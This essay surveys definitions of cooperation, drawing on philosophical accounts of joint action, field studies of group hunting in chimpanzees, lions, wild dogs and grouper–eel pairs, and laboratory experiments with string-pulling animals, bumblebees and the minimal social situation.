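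People can perform either kind of action cooperatively or non-cooperatively. Someone with a cooperative attitude does their part willingly, takes on a reasonable share of any necessary extra work, and is even willing to do optional things when the benefit exceeds the effort. Suppose people are carrying a table on the stairs, and fetching a blanket to cover the banister would take one of them 1 unit of effort and prevent scratches worth 3. A cooperative carrier fetches it, while a non-cooperative one takes as little of the table's weight as he can get away with. The table may reach the landing in both cases. Two people can also play a ruthless game of chess with a cooperative attitude towards the game as a joint activity.

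This classification nearly reverses the one in international relations. Tuomela says that cooperative kinds of action roughly correspond to games in which the players' interests coincide or nearly coincide, provided that the players have agreed to play. The harmony game, which Oye excluded, nearly fits that description. Tuomela also classes buying and selling as non-cooperative, whereas Keohane would count an exchange of tariff cuts as cooperation. Their disagreement is about what to call cooperation, not really about the facts. Keohane wants a word for the way governments deal with conflicting interests, and Tuomela wants one for activities in which helping your partner helps you.

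For Tuomela, joint action in the fullest sense requires the participants to have agreed to act together, at least implicitly, or to believe that they have. He imagines people pushing a small bus that has started to slide down a slippery hill. A passer-by joins in without any agreement, although all the pushers may believe that he is taking part. Tuomela is willing to call this cooperative collective action, but he thinks it is better described as "coaction", or at most as a very weak kind of joint action. He says the same about many people who choose C in a prisoner's dilemma. Some may have a cooperative attitude and accept mutual C as a goal for the group, but without an agreement they are often only interacting.

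Tuomela's definition doesn't exclude coercion, though. If I force you into a business venture with a severe enough threat, you may take part willingly to escape the punishment, and he says our joint action can still be fully cooperative. For him, a cooperative attitude has nothing to do with altruism. Bratman's later work is closer to ordinary usage, since he allows that people can share an intention under coercion but thinks "cooperative" may be a poor description of what they are doing. So if we want to say that a country that gives in to an embargo isn't cooperating, we probably have to exclude coercion explicitly, because requiring a shared intention doesn't rule it out.

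### Who could meet these conditions?

The main objection to these accounts is that they require too much thought. To intend that our plans mesh, I need to understand that you have plans and that they might conflict with mine. Common knowledge also requires me to have beliefs about your beliefs about my beliefs. But as Pacherie points out in *Intentional joint agency* (2013), young children appear to cooperate intentionally long before they have the skills such thoughts require. A toddler can hold a bag open while a parent drops toys into it, but seems unlikely to have beliefs about what the parent thinks the toddler intends.

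This is also a problem for some theories of child development. Several psychologists have suggested that joint activity helps children learn to understand minds, and have used Bratman's definition of joint activity. If his conditions already require a sophisticated understanding of minds, joint activity in his sense can't do much to explain how children acquire that understanding.

Most animals probably don't meet this requirement either. In *Collective Intentionality*, Kaufmann quotes Rakoczy and Tomasello, who deny that chimpanzees collaborate on the basis of joint intentions and coordinated plans, even though chimpanzees hunt in groups. Bacteria can't meet it, although some of them cooperate under West and colleagues' selection-based definition. Many artificial agents are in a similar position. An *independent learner* learns its behaviour from its own experience and treats the other agents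 as part of the environment. It doesn't represent its partner as having intentions, so it can hardly intend to act on them.

A defender of the demanding accounts can reply that toddlers and chimpanzees may be doing something valuable without sharing an intention, and that we should call it something other than cooperation. This position is consistent, but it makes the accounts much less useful to anyone who studies cooperation outside adult humans.

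Paternotte, in *Minimal Cooperation* (2014), observes that most definitions of cooperation give sufficient conditions, not necessary ones. If Bratman's conditions are only sufficient, adults who meet them are cooperating, and a toddler who fails them may be cooperating in some other way. This makes the objection to Bratman much weaker, along with any argument that chimpanzees don't cooperate because they don't meet his conditions.

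### Less demanding accounts

Pacherie responds with a "lite" notion of shared intention, which draws on the economist Michael Bacharach's work on team reasoning. Suppose two players each choose left or right without communicating. They get 2 each if both choose left, 1 each if both choose right, and nothing if their choices differ. A player who asks "what should I do?" has to guess what the partner will choose, and the partner's choice depends on a similar guess. If the player instead asks "what should we do?", they can see that both choosing left is best, and so they choose left. Reasoning this way requires thinking of the two players as a group, but it doesn't require most of the layers of belief about each other's beliefs. That seems to demand less of toddlers, although they may not think of themselves as members of a group in the right way.

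Paternotte's model case is a mass action such as a demonstration. Demonstrators are adults who can reason about other minds, but there are too many of them to meet Bratman's conditions. In a march of 50,000 people, nobody can respond to each of the others' intentions, check that all the detailed plans mesh, or stand ready to help everyone who might need it. Most of the marchers don't know that most of the others exist as individuals. If a demonstration is cooperation, then a definition of cooperation can't require what Bratman requires of two house painters.

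*Minimal Cooperation* mostly weakens the classical conditions rather than discarding them. Its definition still sets conditions on what the participants intend, what they know, how their choices affect one another, and what end they pursue, but it no longer requires each participant to track and support every other. The definition is stricter in one respect. Paternotte makes the rationality of taking part a requirement for cooperation and uses game theory to specify it, while other accounts usually treat it as desirable but optional.

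Rationality might have to play a larger role in a crowd. Suppose a march will have an effect only if at least 10,000 people turn up. Going is sensible for someone who wants that effect and expects enough others to come, but it may be pointless for the same person if they expect to be alone. The marchers don't need to agree on anything in advance, because each one's reason to go already depends on what they expect the others to do.

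Searle's runners have no comparable reason. Each wants to be dry himself and would be just as content if everyone else stayed out in the rain. Running is his best choice regardless of what the others do. A weakened definition still excludes the runners as long as it requires a common end, or choices that depend on what others are likely to do.

The common end is the more important of the two requirements. A definition that kept only the rational and strategic conditions would count the selfish predators that watch one another during the hunt as cooperating, even though their mutual benefit is accidental. Anyone who weakens Bratman's conditions to include infants or crowds runs this risk.

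In *Joint Action* (2020), Paternotte argues for a pluralist view of joint action, on which there doesn't have to be one correct definition. He discusses demonstrations, deliberations and free collective improvisation, which don't fit the usual concepts easily. His view seems reasonable, since a jazz session has little in common with a protest march. If there are several definitions, a researcher who claims that some agents cooperate should say which conditions they meet, because the word alone could refer to different sets of conditions.

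### Is it enough to intend the group's benefit?

The graduates without a pact are a useful test because they act in order to benefit humanity, an aim that the invisible hand was supposed to make unnecessary. If they are right about economics, humanity does benefit. Still, most of the philosophers who discuss them agree with Searle that they aren't acting together.

Tieffenbach (2013), in *Invisible-hand explanations*, also concludes from the case that an invisible-hand explanation can apply when agents have the result in mind, or even aim at it, provided that they see it as the sum of what each does alone and not as something they do jointly. The standard view limits such explanations to results that the agents didn't have in mind. On her view, the same kind of explanation can cover both Smith's merchant and Searle's graduates, even though only the graduates are benevolent.

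She also shows that people can aim at a benefit and get it without bringing it about intentionally. In a fable by La Fontaine, a father tells his lazy sons that there is treasure buried in his land. They dig up the whole field and find none, but become rich because the digging has made the soil fertile. They intended to get rich and did, but not in the way they had planned. The graduates could be in the same position if their profits helped humanity in a way their theory didn't predict.

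Even if everything goes as the graduates expect, they lack any connection to one another. According to Ludwig, none of them intends that *all* of them be agents of the helping, because each forms his plan without reference to anyone else. Bratman's later conditions, as *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* lists them, are not met either. They require the participants' intentions to depend on one another to persist, but a graduate without a pact would go on making money for humanity even if all his classmates gave up.

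There is something cooperative about him, because he acts for other people's benefit. If he did so across many situations, he would have much of what we mean by *cooperativeness*. He may be a better person to have around than Tuomela's coerced business partner, who takes part in a fully cooperative joint action only because he is afraid. But having a cooperative disposition is different from cooperating with a particular person.

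The pact supplies the connection between the graduates, but it does not meet all of Bratman's conditions. After making it, they work separately and may never respond to one another's plans again. They may even be business rivals who would be glad to see one another fail, so they probably lack mutual responsiveness and mutual support. The pact does give them a claim on one another. If the others all went into teaching instead, a graduate could complain that they had broken their word, a complaint he would not have without the pact.

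## Field observation of animals that hunt in groups

Chimpanzees and lions can't tell us whether they made a pact, as Searle's graduates could, so a researcher in the field has to judge whether a hunt was cooperative from where the animals went, when they moved and who ate afterwards.

### Four levels of organisation

Christophe and Hedwige Boesch studied wild chimpanzees in the Taï National Park, a rainforest in Ivory Coast, where the apes mostly hunt colobus monkeys. In *Hunting Behavior of Wild Chimpanzees in the Tai National Park* (Boesch and Boesch, 1989), they distinguish hunters from bystanders. A bystander may watch the prey and follow from below, but it becomes a hunter only when it climbs to the monkeys' height and turns towards them, or rushes at prey on the ground. A group hunt needs at least two hunters acting at the same time against the same prey or group of prey. They then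 sort group hunts into four levels, which researchers have since applied to other species.

| Level | What the hunters do | What the observer must see |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Similar actions against the same prey, unrelated in time or space | At least two animals stalking or chasing the same prey at once |
| Synchrony | Similar actions, related in time | Hunters that start together or change speed to keep in time |
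| Coordination | Similar actions, related in time and space | Hunters that come from different directions or adjust their positions to one another |
| Collaboration | Different actions that complement one another | One hunter driving the prey while another blocks its escape, for example |

"Coordination" is narrower here than in its general sense, which would already cover synchrony.

The levels describe how a hunt is organised, regardless of whether it succeeds. Boesch and Boesch chose this deliberately, because the same elaborate hunt might bring in more prey in one population but not in another. Under a definition based on results, it would then count as cooperation only in the first.

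By this scale, the Taï chimpanzees collaborated in 68% of 72 group hunts, compared with 19% of 31 at Gombe and none of 8 at Mahale, both in Tanzania. One observer recorded all the Taï hunts, and he could see at most 20 metres at ground level in the forest. The Tanzanian figures come from other researchers' accounts. The gap is probably too wide for differences in method alone to explain.

The scale favours large groups because each hunt is scored by the highest level that any of its hunters reaches at any point. If each hunter has a one in five chance of ending up across an escape route for its own reasons, at least one will seem to be blocking in 36% of hunts with two hunters and 74% of hunts with six. At Taï, the share of hunts with collaboration rose from 27% with two hunters to 100% with six or more. Larger groups may have been better organised, but they also had more hunters who could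 seem to be blocking by chance.

Chimpanzees at Taï also succeeded more often when more of them hunted. One or two hunters made a kill in 2 of 17 hunts, and three or more did so in 35 of 63. Boesch and Boesch found no such increase in the data from Gombe, where chimpanzees hunt well alone. Curt Busse's *Do Chimpanzees Hunt Cooperatively?* (1978), based on 64 hunts there, was the first report of wild chimpanzees catching red colobus on their own. The trees at Gombe are only about 15 metres high, whereas the monkeys at Taï sit 40 or 50 metres up in a canopy with many escape routes. So even a selfish chimpanzee would have more reason to hunt with others at Taï.

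### Do chimpanzees have roles?

The strongest claims about teamwork concern what the hunters do once they are in the trees. Boesch (2002), in *Cooperative Hunting Roles among Tai Chimpanzees*, distinguishes four roles:

- A driver follows the monkeys in one direction without trying to catch up with them.
- A blocker places himself in a tree so as to stop the monkeys going that way.
- A chaser pursues a monkey as fast as he can.
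- An ambusher gets out of sight into a tree that the monkeys haven't reached yet, and rushes at them when they arrive.

Boesch recorded 1,402 movements by males in 248 hunts between 1987 and 1995. Driving made up 40% of them, chasing 27% and ambushing 21%. Every male played all four roles at some time, but the older males ambushed more, and Boesch estimates that the difficult roles take about 20 years to learn. An ambusher has to predict which tree the monkeys will flee to and how soon they will get there. Hunters attempted such predictions 262 times and went to the wrong tree only four times. A few times, a hunter seemed to predict how another chimpanzee's next move would change the monkeys' path.

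The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who denies that chimpanzees form joint intentions, thinks instead that each chimpanzee in these hunts takes the remaining position that gives it the best chance of catching the monkey. If so, they surround the monkey without any of them intending to help the others.

Suppose a monkey can escape to three trees. It picks the first with probability 40%, the second with 35% and the third with 25%, and an ape waiting there always catches it. If two apes wait in the same tree, each is equally likely to make the catch. The first ape to arrive takes the first tree. The second ape takes the second tree, where its chance is 35%, because joining the first ape would give it only 20%. The third ape takes the third tree, where its chance is 25%, because it would have only 20% in the first tree or 17.5% in the second. An ape is now waiting in every tree, so the monkey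 is certain to be caught.

Part of Boesch's argument against simpler explanations is that he never saw apes compete for the best ambush position and found no correlation between how often a hunter ambushed and whether he made a capture. Both findings are weaker evidence than they look. In the example, the second ape gains little by fighting over the first tree, because 35% is nearly as good as 40%. If each newcomer goes wherever its chances are best, the chances in different positions will tend to even out, so position may not predict captures very well.

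Drivers are harder for Tomasello to explain because they supposedly aren't trying to catch anything, but that is the observer's judgement. An observer can see that an ape keeps its distance from the monkeys, but it might do so because it is afraid of them. Young males do much of the driving, and adult colobus chase young chimpanzees away, so driving may be the best that a young male can manage.

For his other argument, Boesch timed how long each animal ate meat after a successful hunt. All rows after the first exclude hunters that made the catch themselves.

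| Part in the hunt | Average minutes spent eating |
|---|---|
| Caught the prey | 58.6 |
| Ambushed, also predicting another hunter's effect on the prey | 54.3 |
| Ambushed, predicting the prey's direction and speed | 44.8 |
| Ambushed, predicting direction only | 27.3 |
| Drove or chased | 24.2 |
| Stood by | 27.8 |

Boesch concludes that the apes keep track of what each hunter contributes and reward those in decisive roles with more meat. Another possible explanation is that skilled ambushers might eat more because they are closer when the prey dies. Boesch replies that the captor's call brings everyone running, and that the apes eat hardly any meat in the first few minutes.

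At the bottom of the table, drivers and chasers who caught nothing ate for no longer than bystanders. This is hard to explain whether the apes are cooperating or acting selfishly, because the group doesn't seem to reward them for helping, and a selfish ape would seem to do as well by staying on the ground. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of chasing, because a chaser who succeeds is counted in the top row. This is less of a problem for driving, if drivers really don't try to catch anything. Perhaps young males drive for the practice.

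### Starting the hunt and sharing the meat

A group hunt can also start because one animal is eager to hunt. Gilby, Machanda and colleagues (2015), in *Impact hunters catalyse cooperative hunting in two wild chimpanzee communities*, used a combined 70 years of records from three communities. Five males in two of the communities hunted unusually often for their age. A group hunt was more likely when one of these "impact hunters" was present, and these males hunted first more often than expected by chance. In both communities, hunting declined after an impact hunter died or stopped hunting much.

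Male colobus defend their group aggressively, and a lone chimpanzee has to face all of them. Once an impact hunter has climbed up and is keeping the defenders busy, the others can hunt at less risk, even if the impact hunter doesn't intend to help them. ASU News' *Chaos or collaboration?* (2015) sums up the apes' strategy as "every chimpanzee for himself", and Gilby and colleagues call the result a by-product mutualism.

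Larger parties may also hunt more often partly because they are more likely to include an impact hunter. At Kanyawara in Uganda, according to *When cooperation begets cooperation*, the chance of a hunt rises from under 5% with two males to about 40% with ten. In a community of ten males that includes two impact hunters, a random pair will contain at least one of them only 38% of the time, while a party of all ten always will. An observer who recorded only party size might conclude that chimpanzees wait for enough partners before they hunt.

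Boesch and Boesch report that the hunting success of chimpanzees at Taï rose from 39% in the first year of close observation to 75% in the second. The only change they could find was that a young male called Snoopy had grown stronger and refused to give up. The other hunters waited for him to get the hunt moving again.

Joining a hunt is worthwhile only if enough of the hunters get meat. *Economic profitability of social predation among wild chimpanzees* found that a male's chance of getting meat increased with the number of hunters. In the largest parties, however, males that hadn't hunted were as likely to get meat as males that had, which gave them a good reason to leave the hunting to others.

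In *Reward of labor coordination and hunting success in wild chimpanzees*, Samuni, Preis and colleagues (2018) found a clearer reward for hunters in two other groups at Taï. They observed 143 hunts, 80 of them successful, and could identify the hunters and trace the sharing in 53 of the successes. Excluding the animals that made the catch, 97% of hunters who begged got a share, compared with 70% of bystanders who begged. Neither persistence nor a head start seems to explain the difference, since hunters didn't beg for longer or harass the owner more often, and bystanders on the ground often reached the meat first. By contrast, in an experiment with captive chimpanzees, *How chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders* (John, Duguid and colleagues, 2019) found that sharing depended on being close to the food, not on having helped to get it.

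Suppose a hunt has a 50% chance of success and one more hunter would raise it to 55%. At the rates Samuni and colleagues report, an ape that stays out and begs has a 0.50 × 0.70 = 35% chance of meat, while one that joins has a 0.55 × 0.97 = 53% chance. If hunters and bystanders both had a 70% chance of a share after a successful hunt, joining would raise the ape's chance of meat only from 35% to 38.5%, which may not justify the risk of being bitten by a colobus. Hunters' better chance of a share therefore helps to explain how group hunting survives at Taï, but it also gives a completely selfish ape a reason to take part.

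Samuni and colleagues conclude that hunting at Taï is cooperative, whereas Gilby and colleagues describe a by-product. They studied different populations, so both may be right about their own animals, but they also use different standards. Samuni and colleagues judge cooperation by its outcomes, treating hunting as cooperative if taking part together increases success and hunters benefit more than bystanders. They say they did not investigate whether the hunters coordinated their movements.

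Researchers also studied the searches that come before many chimpanzee hunts, when the animals walk quietly and close together and often pause. Hunts that followed a search succeeded 65% of the time, and other hunts 42%. More chimpanzees hunted after a search, but searching was still linked to success when the researchers allowed for that. Searching might prepare the chimpanzees to act together, or they might search on days when they are keen to hunt. Chimpanzees in Gabon search in much the same way. *Hunting of mammals by central chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes)* describes one or two of them climbing towards the prey while the rest sit silently on the ground and watch. Some of the watchers join the chase when it begins, and others never do.

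### Lions that wait

A waiting lion is similarly hard to interpret, because it may be lying in ambush or leaving the work to others. Stander (1992), in *Cooperative Hunting in Lions*, watched four prides on the open plains of Etosha in Namibia, mostly at night. He analysed 486 hunts in which the lionesses took different paths. Those on the "wings" circled the prey and often started the attack, while those in the "centre" waited and most often caught animals fleeing the others. Wings stalked an average of 320 metres and centres 30.

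Individual lionesses had preferred positions, but they adjusted to one another. Stander recorded 145 hunts in which two lionesses, numbers 34 and 39, hunted as a pair. In 116 of them, number 34 stalked from the left and number 39 from the middle or right. In the other 29, number 34 stalked from the right and number 39 from the middle or left. This is hard to explain without coordination, but it doesn't show that either lioness cared whether the other ate. Prey that runs from one lion is likely to run towards the opposite side, so a selfish lion would benefit from being there.

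A lioness on the wing who gets part of a shared carcass probably eats better than she would alone, even if she never makes a kill, because lone hunts at Etosha succeeded only 2.3% of the time. Her role therefore need not be generous, even though she walks ten times as far as a centre and another lioness usually makes the catch. Stander also found that wings were lighter than centres on average, so each lioness may have been doing what suited her build.

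Hunts with this division of labour succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 14% for lone hunts and hunts in which every lioness stalked straight at the prey. The formation may well have helped, but lionesses might also spread out more often when the prey or the ground already favours them.

Scheel and Packer (1991), in *Group hunting behaviour of lions*, measured what each lion did in 64 group hunts in the Serengeti and sorted the behaviour into three strategies. "Pursuing" lions took an active part in groups where individuals behaved differently, "conforming" lions did the same as everyone else, and "refraining" lions did not take part. Lions refrained more often when the prey was warthog, which seems easier to catch, and less often when it was zebra or buffalo. Scheel and Packer concluded that the refraining lions were cheating.

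Suppose four lions share each carcass, each share is worth 10 units, and joining a hunt takes effort equivalent to 1 unit. If joining a zebra hunt raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, the joiner expects to gain 2 units, so even a selfish lion would join. If joining a warthog hunt adds only 5 points, the joiner expects to gain 0.5 units, so a selfish lion would not join. A lion that cared equally about all four would count the group's total gain from the warthog hunt, which is 2 units, and join both hunts. On these numbers, a lion that joins the zebra hunt but not the warthog hunt is selfish. But if an extra lion added only 1 point to the warthog hunt, the total gain would be 0.4 units, and even the caring lion would not join. To tell a selfish lion from a caring one, an observer would have to know how much difference the lion would have made to a hunt it didn't join.

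Stander's findings on lions don't necessarily conflict with Scheel and Packer's. Lone hunters usually fail in Etosha, so we would expect fewer lions to hold back there. Stander reports that every lioness present took part in all of his 486 hunts, but he counted a lioness as hunting cooperatively even if she stayed still, as long as she was alert and staring at the prey while others stalked it. Such a lioness can be hard to distinguish from one that is watching others hunt. Holding back need not hurt the group, at least in Boza and Számadó's model (*Beneficial laggards*, 2010), where lions that skip the hunt may defend the territory instead.

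### Wild dogs that share what they catch

African wild dogs' reputation as tireless team hunters rests largely on observations from the open plains of East Africa. Most surviving packs live in woodland, where hunts are difficult to watch. For *Additive opportunistic capture explains group hunting benefits in African wild dogs* (2016), Hubel, Myatt and colleagues followed dogs in Botswana for three months and saw only one kill from start to finish. They therefore fitted all six adults of one pack with collars that recorded detailed position and acceleration data, and collected data on 1,119 high-speed chases.

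The dogs travelled together, but their chases were mostly short and separate. In 40% of the chases that involved three or more dogs, most or all of the dogs scattered in different directions. In the rest they ran roughly the same way, but Hubel and colleagues found no sign of blocking or other distinct roles. Each dog made a kill in 15.5% of its chases. The pack's success rose with the number of dogs running, but no more than multiplying this rate by the number of dogs would predict. After a kill, the pack gathered at the carcass and ate together.

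Multiplying one dog's success rate by the number of dogs somewhat overestimates how often a pack would succeed without teamwork. If three dogs hunt independently, each with a 15.5% success rate, the chance that at least one makes a kill is 1 − 0.845³, or about 40%, whereas three times 15.5% is 46.5%. With five dogs the figures are about 57% and 77.5%. The pack could therefore have gained something from teamwork and still succeeded less often than multiplication predicts. However, an individual dog's success rate didn't increase significantly when others were running, which makes a large benefit from teamwork unlikely.

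The collars also didn't record the prey. Hubel and colleagues inferred kills from where the dogs stopped and gathered. Because the dogs rarely finished in the same place, they concluded that the dogs usually chased different animals. Less detailed data from 18 dogs in 13 other packs showed similar movement patterns, but the evidence about teamwork comes from one pack in one kind of habitat, so it doesn't refute the earlier accounts from the plains.

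If Hubel and colleagues are right, the dogs in this pack cooperated by sharing food but did not cooperate in the chase. Sharing matters a lot to a dog when more than four out of five of its own chases fail.

### A grouper calls an eel

Two animals can also signal to each other, coordinate closely and both eat better without either giving anything up. For *Interspecific Communicative and Coordinated Hunting between Groupers and Giant Moray Eels* (2006), Bshary, Hohner and colleagues followed 14 groupers in the Red Sea for a total of about 406 hours. Groupers hunt in open water by day, and small fish escape from them into holes in the coral. Moray eels hunt inside those holes, and small fish escape from them into open water, so the prey has nowhere safe to go when both predators are there.

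Morays normally rest during the day, so a grouper looking for a hunting partner has to wake one up. It swims to within a few centimetres of the eel's head and shakes its own head several times a second. The two fish went off together after 70 of 120 such signals, but after only 11 of 38 visits without a signal. Sometimes, when prey had fled into a crevice, a grouper fetched an eel from up to 15 metres away and seemed to lead it to the spot.

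Groupers caught 0.19 fish per hour with an eel and 0.04 per hour without one. Eels caught 0.36 per hour with a grouper, and Bshary and colleagues never saw an eel catch anything alone by day. These rates are rough because they rest on only 11 catches made while the two species were together, six by groupers and five by eels. But many of the associations lasted far longer than chance meetings would, and it seems fairly clear that both species benefit.

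Even so, Bshary and colleagues call the outcome a by-product mutualism. They saw neither fish do anything that helped the other at the expense of its own hunting. Each hunted as it does alone, and whichever caught the prey immediately swallowed it whole, so there was nothing to share or fight over. Each fish could have learned to take part simply because it catches more when the other is nearby.

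The grouper's head shaking is harder to classify than the hunting. It helps the eel, and it would be useless to the grouper if eels gained nothing and stopped coming. If natural selection has favoured the signal because of this benefit to the eel, it would count as cooperation under West and colleagues' definition. It also resembles Connor's pseudo-reciprocity, since the grouper makes a small effort to get the eel to hunt for the eel's own benefit. But if groupers learn to signal from experience, selection may not have favoured the signal for that reason. Either way, a selfish hunter can benefit from communicating, so calls and signals aren't enough to show that animals are trying to help one another.

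Bshary and colleagues make a similar point about the Taï chimpanzees. Other researchers have treated signalling to start a joint hunt as a major intellectual achievement. But if a fish can do something similar, the difference between Taï and other chimpanzee populations may depend more on where they live than on how they think.

### When hunting stops paying

Field observation can establish how often hunts succeed, when each animal moves and where it goes. It usually can't show whether an animal would keep to its role if doing something else benefited it more.

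Bshary and colleagues knew that six of their groupers had just eaten a fish when observation began. None of the six signalled to an eel in the next two hours, although all of them did so on other days. A grouper that cared whether eels ate might have kept signalling. The sample is small, but the result is what we would expect if groupers signal in order to feed themselves.

Boesch describes a case, first reported by Shirley Strum, among baboons at Gilgil in Kenya. The group hunted regularly while its dominant male was also its main hunter, and the others were content with scraps. After he lost his rank, the new dominant male stole everything he caught. The deposed male stopped hunting, and soon the rest of the group did too.

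Nobody has been able to arrange the equivalent for a Taï driver. An observer could look for moments when a monkey comes within a driver's reach and note whether he grabs it or keeps driving, but such moments are probably rare and hard to see from the forest floor. Even a driver who let the monkey pass might only be afraid of it, or might expect a bigger share from someone else's catch. To rule out the second explanation, a researcher would have to stop the chimpanzees from sharing meat and see whether the driver still drove.

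## Laboratory experiments that hide, remove or replace the partner

*Pigs solve a cooperative task without showing a clear understanding* points out that field observation rarely shows what animals understand about cooperating. Researchers have therefore turned to experiments in which they control the partner.

These experiments change what a subject can know about its partner and test whether its behaviour changes. If an animal pulls a rope just as readily when nobody is at the other end, its pulling probably wasn't a response to a partner. If people give as much money to a computer as to a stranger, their gifts to strangers may have little to do with the strangers' welfare. A change in behaviour is harder to interpret, because a subject can respond to a partner without caring about it. An animal might wait for its partner, for example, only because it can't move the rope alone.

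### Two animals and one string

Many of the animal experiments use a task that Hirata and Fuwa designed, according to *Cooperating elephants mitigate competition until the stakes get too high*. Food sits on a platform out of reach. A single string runs through loops on the platform, with both ends within the animals' reach. The platform slides towards the animals if two of them pull at the same time, but if only one pulls, the string slips out of the loops and the food stays where it is.

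Two animals can succeed at this without noticing each other. Suppose each walks straight to its end of the string, arrives at a random moment between 2 and 6 seconds after release, and starts to pull. If they get the food whenever they start within a second of each other, they will succeed about 44% of the time.

In 2006, the biologist Ronald Noë used the phrase "acting apart together", which *Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game* explains as two animals acting independently and succeeding by sheer coincidence. The paper defines cooperation by its results, so it needs Noë's phrase to distinguish such coincidences from cooperation.

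The usual control is to let one animal reach the string and release its partner later. An animal that takes its partner into account should wait before pulling. Pulling on arrival loses the string every time, so the 44% in the example falls to zero.

Elephants have waited 45 seconds for a partner and chimpanzees 30, according to *Keas Perform Similarly to Chimpanzees and Elephants when Solving Collaborative Tasks*, whereas dogs waited 2 seconds but not 15. *Wolves and dogs recruit human partners in the cooperative string-pulling task* lists rooks, grey parrots and ravens among the species that don't wait, though studies disagree on ravens. A pair of rooks and a pair of elephants could therefore succeed equally often when released together, and only delaying one partner would show that the elephants were doing something different.

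An elephant could learn to wait for a partner without understanding what the partner contributes. Over many trials, it could learn that pulling brings food when another elephant is beside it and nothing when it's alone. The elephants' waiting therefore doesn't show that elephants understand the need for a partner while rooks don't.

Failure to wait is also weak evidence, because it may depend on training. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* compares two studies of kea, a parrot from New Zealand, that used similar methods. The birds succeeded 18.9% of the time in one and more than 83% of the time in the other. In the less successful study, they had learned the task with a human who always held the other end and pulled along with them, so they never had to watch their partner's timing. In the other, each bird had gradually learned by itself that both ends had to be held at once. *Kea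 cooperate better with sharing affiliates* notes that species in the published studies haven't had equal training either, so an elephant with more practice than a rook might look cleverer than it is.

Further controls can test whether an animal responds to its partner's presence or to what the partner does. If the partner stands by the string and does nothing, an animal that waits only for a partner to be there should still pull, while one that attends to the partner's actions should hold off until the partner picks up the string. *Dogs take into account the actions of a human partner* notes that animals that attend only to a partner's presence are open to free-riding, since a partner can be present without doing any work.

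None of these controls tests whether the animal wants its partner to eat, since even a selfish elephant gets its own food by waiting. An experimenter could test this by giving the subject its share in advance and seeing whether it still pulls for its partner.

### Bees that wait for a partner

Bumblebees usually forage alone, so they make an interesting test of how much a simple learner can do. Loukola, Antinoja and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence for socially influenced and potentially actively coordinated cooperation by bumblebees*, trained pairs of bees on two tasks that required both members to push at once. They sort joint behaviour into four categories, which they take from Duguid and Melis:

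- By-product collaboration, in which each animal acts for itself and the joint result follows.
- Socially influenced cooperation, in which animals respond to each other's presence or behaviour without intending to coordinate.
- Actively coordinated collaboration, in which they intentionally coordinate and have some understanding of the partner's role.
- Collaboration based on shared intentionality, in which they also represent a common goal and commit to it together.

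In one task, a small block covered a hole containing sugar water. The researchers controlled the block with magnets under the floor, so that a pair of bees got the reward only by pushing together. Other bees learned to push the same kind of block alone. In the test, the researchers released one bee and held back its partner until the first bee had landed by a block, or until 30 seconds after it landed. The bees trained alone took the same test with another bee that arrived late.

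This control matters because a late arrival might distract any bee. Loukola and colleagues estimate that bees trained in pairs took about 24 times as long to make their first push as bees trained alone, though the uncertainty is large (95% interval 12 to 47). Some bees trained in pairs pushed only once their partner was at the block, which no bee trained alone did.

In the other task, each bee walked down a transparent tunnel beside its partner's tunnel, and the experimenter opened a door at the far end once both bees touched it together. When the researchers delayed the partner, about a third of the first bees to enter turned round before reaching the door, whereas none of the seven bees trained alone did. Loukola and colleagues at first found no significant slowing in the delay test compared with the end of training. They found it only after excluding the runs in which a bee turned round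 early, so I put less weight on the slowing than on the turning.

The most suggestive result comes from bees that met while walking in opposite directions in neighbouring tunnels. The bee heading away from the door turned back towards it in 73 cases, while the bee heading for the door turned away in only one. If the bees had simply followed each other, both kinds of turn should have been common.

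The experiments make it hard to call the bees' success a by-product of two separate efforts, but they don't show that a bee understands why it needs a partner. Loukola and colleagues acknowledge that the bees may have come to associate another bee at the door with sugar. If so, a bee heading away would turn back when it saw another bee approach the door, and a bee already heading there would have no reason to change course. The results from bees trained alone don't rule this out, because those bees never had a chance to learn the association.

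It might help to train a further group of bees, each tested alone, to push a door that opens only when a lamp is on, and then to delay the lamp. If those bees also waited, wandered off and hurried back when it lit up, that would suggest that bees treat a partner more as a useful signal than as a collaborator.

### Rewarding somebody you don't know exists

People can improve each other's results with even less awareness than this. In the 1950s, the psychologist Joseph Sidowski put pairs of people in separate rooms without telling either about the other. Each had an electrode on one hand, two buttons and a counter that showed points, and had to collect points and avoid shocks. Neither knew that their buttons affected only the person in the other room. One button gave that person points, and the other gave them a shock.

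This is the *minimal social situation*. Colman, Pulford and colleagues (2010) give a more everyday example in *Learning to cooperate without awareness in multiplayer minimal social situations*. Every morning, Alf packs either raisins or cheese sticks for his son, and Beth packs either popcorn or peanuts for her daughter. The children secretly share their snacks. Alf's son is allergic to peanuts and Beth's daughter to cheese, so each parent's choice determines whether the other's child falls ill, though neither parent knows it.

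People can solve the problem with a simple rule, repeating their last choice after a reward and switching after a punishment. Let C be the button that rewards the other person and D the button that punishes them. If both people follow the rule and press at the same time, they can start with CC, CD, DC or DD.

| First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | C, C | C, C |
| D, D | C, C | C, C |
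| C, D | D, D | C, C |
| D, C | D, D | C, C |

If both start with C, both get points and neither ever changes. If both start with D, both get shocks and switch to C. If one starts with C and the other with D, the person who pressed C gets a shock and switches to D, while the person who pressed D gets points and stays with D. Both are now pressing D, so both get shocks and switch to C. The pair therefore reaches mutual reward within two rounds of any start.

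The rule also recovers from mistakes. If one of them presses D by accident after they have settled on C, both press D in the next round and return to C in the round after.

### The same rule when people take turns

The payoffs and the rule stay the same, but the outcome is completely different when the two people press alternately, each reacting to what the other has just done to them.

When both people's presses are listed in order, the last press before each move is the other person's, and the one before that is the mover's own previous choice. If the other person has just pressed C, the mover gets points and repeats their own previous choice. If the other person has just pressed D, the mover switches. The next press is therefore C if the last two presses match and D if they differ.

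If the first two presses are both C, every later press is therefore C. Any other opening leads into the repeating sequence D, D, C. The pair can't leave this loop because, after the opening, a C can follow another C only if the press before them was also C. Two Cs in a row can therefore occur only if every earlier press was C.

If the opening presses are random, three pairs in four end up in the loop, where each person is rewarded only a third of the time, compared with half the time if both pressed at random. Only a mistake can get them out. If someone presses C just after a C, when the rule requires D, the two will reward each other until another mistake puts them back in the loop.

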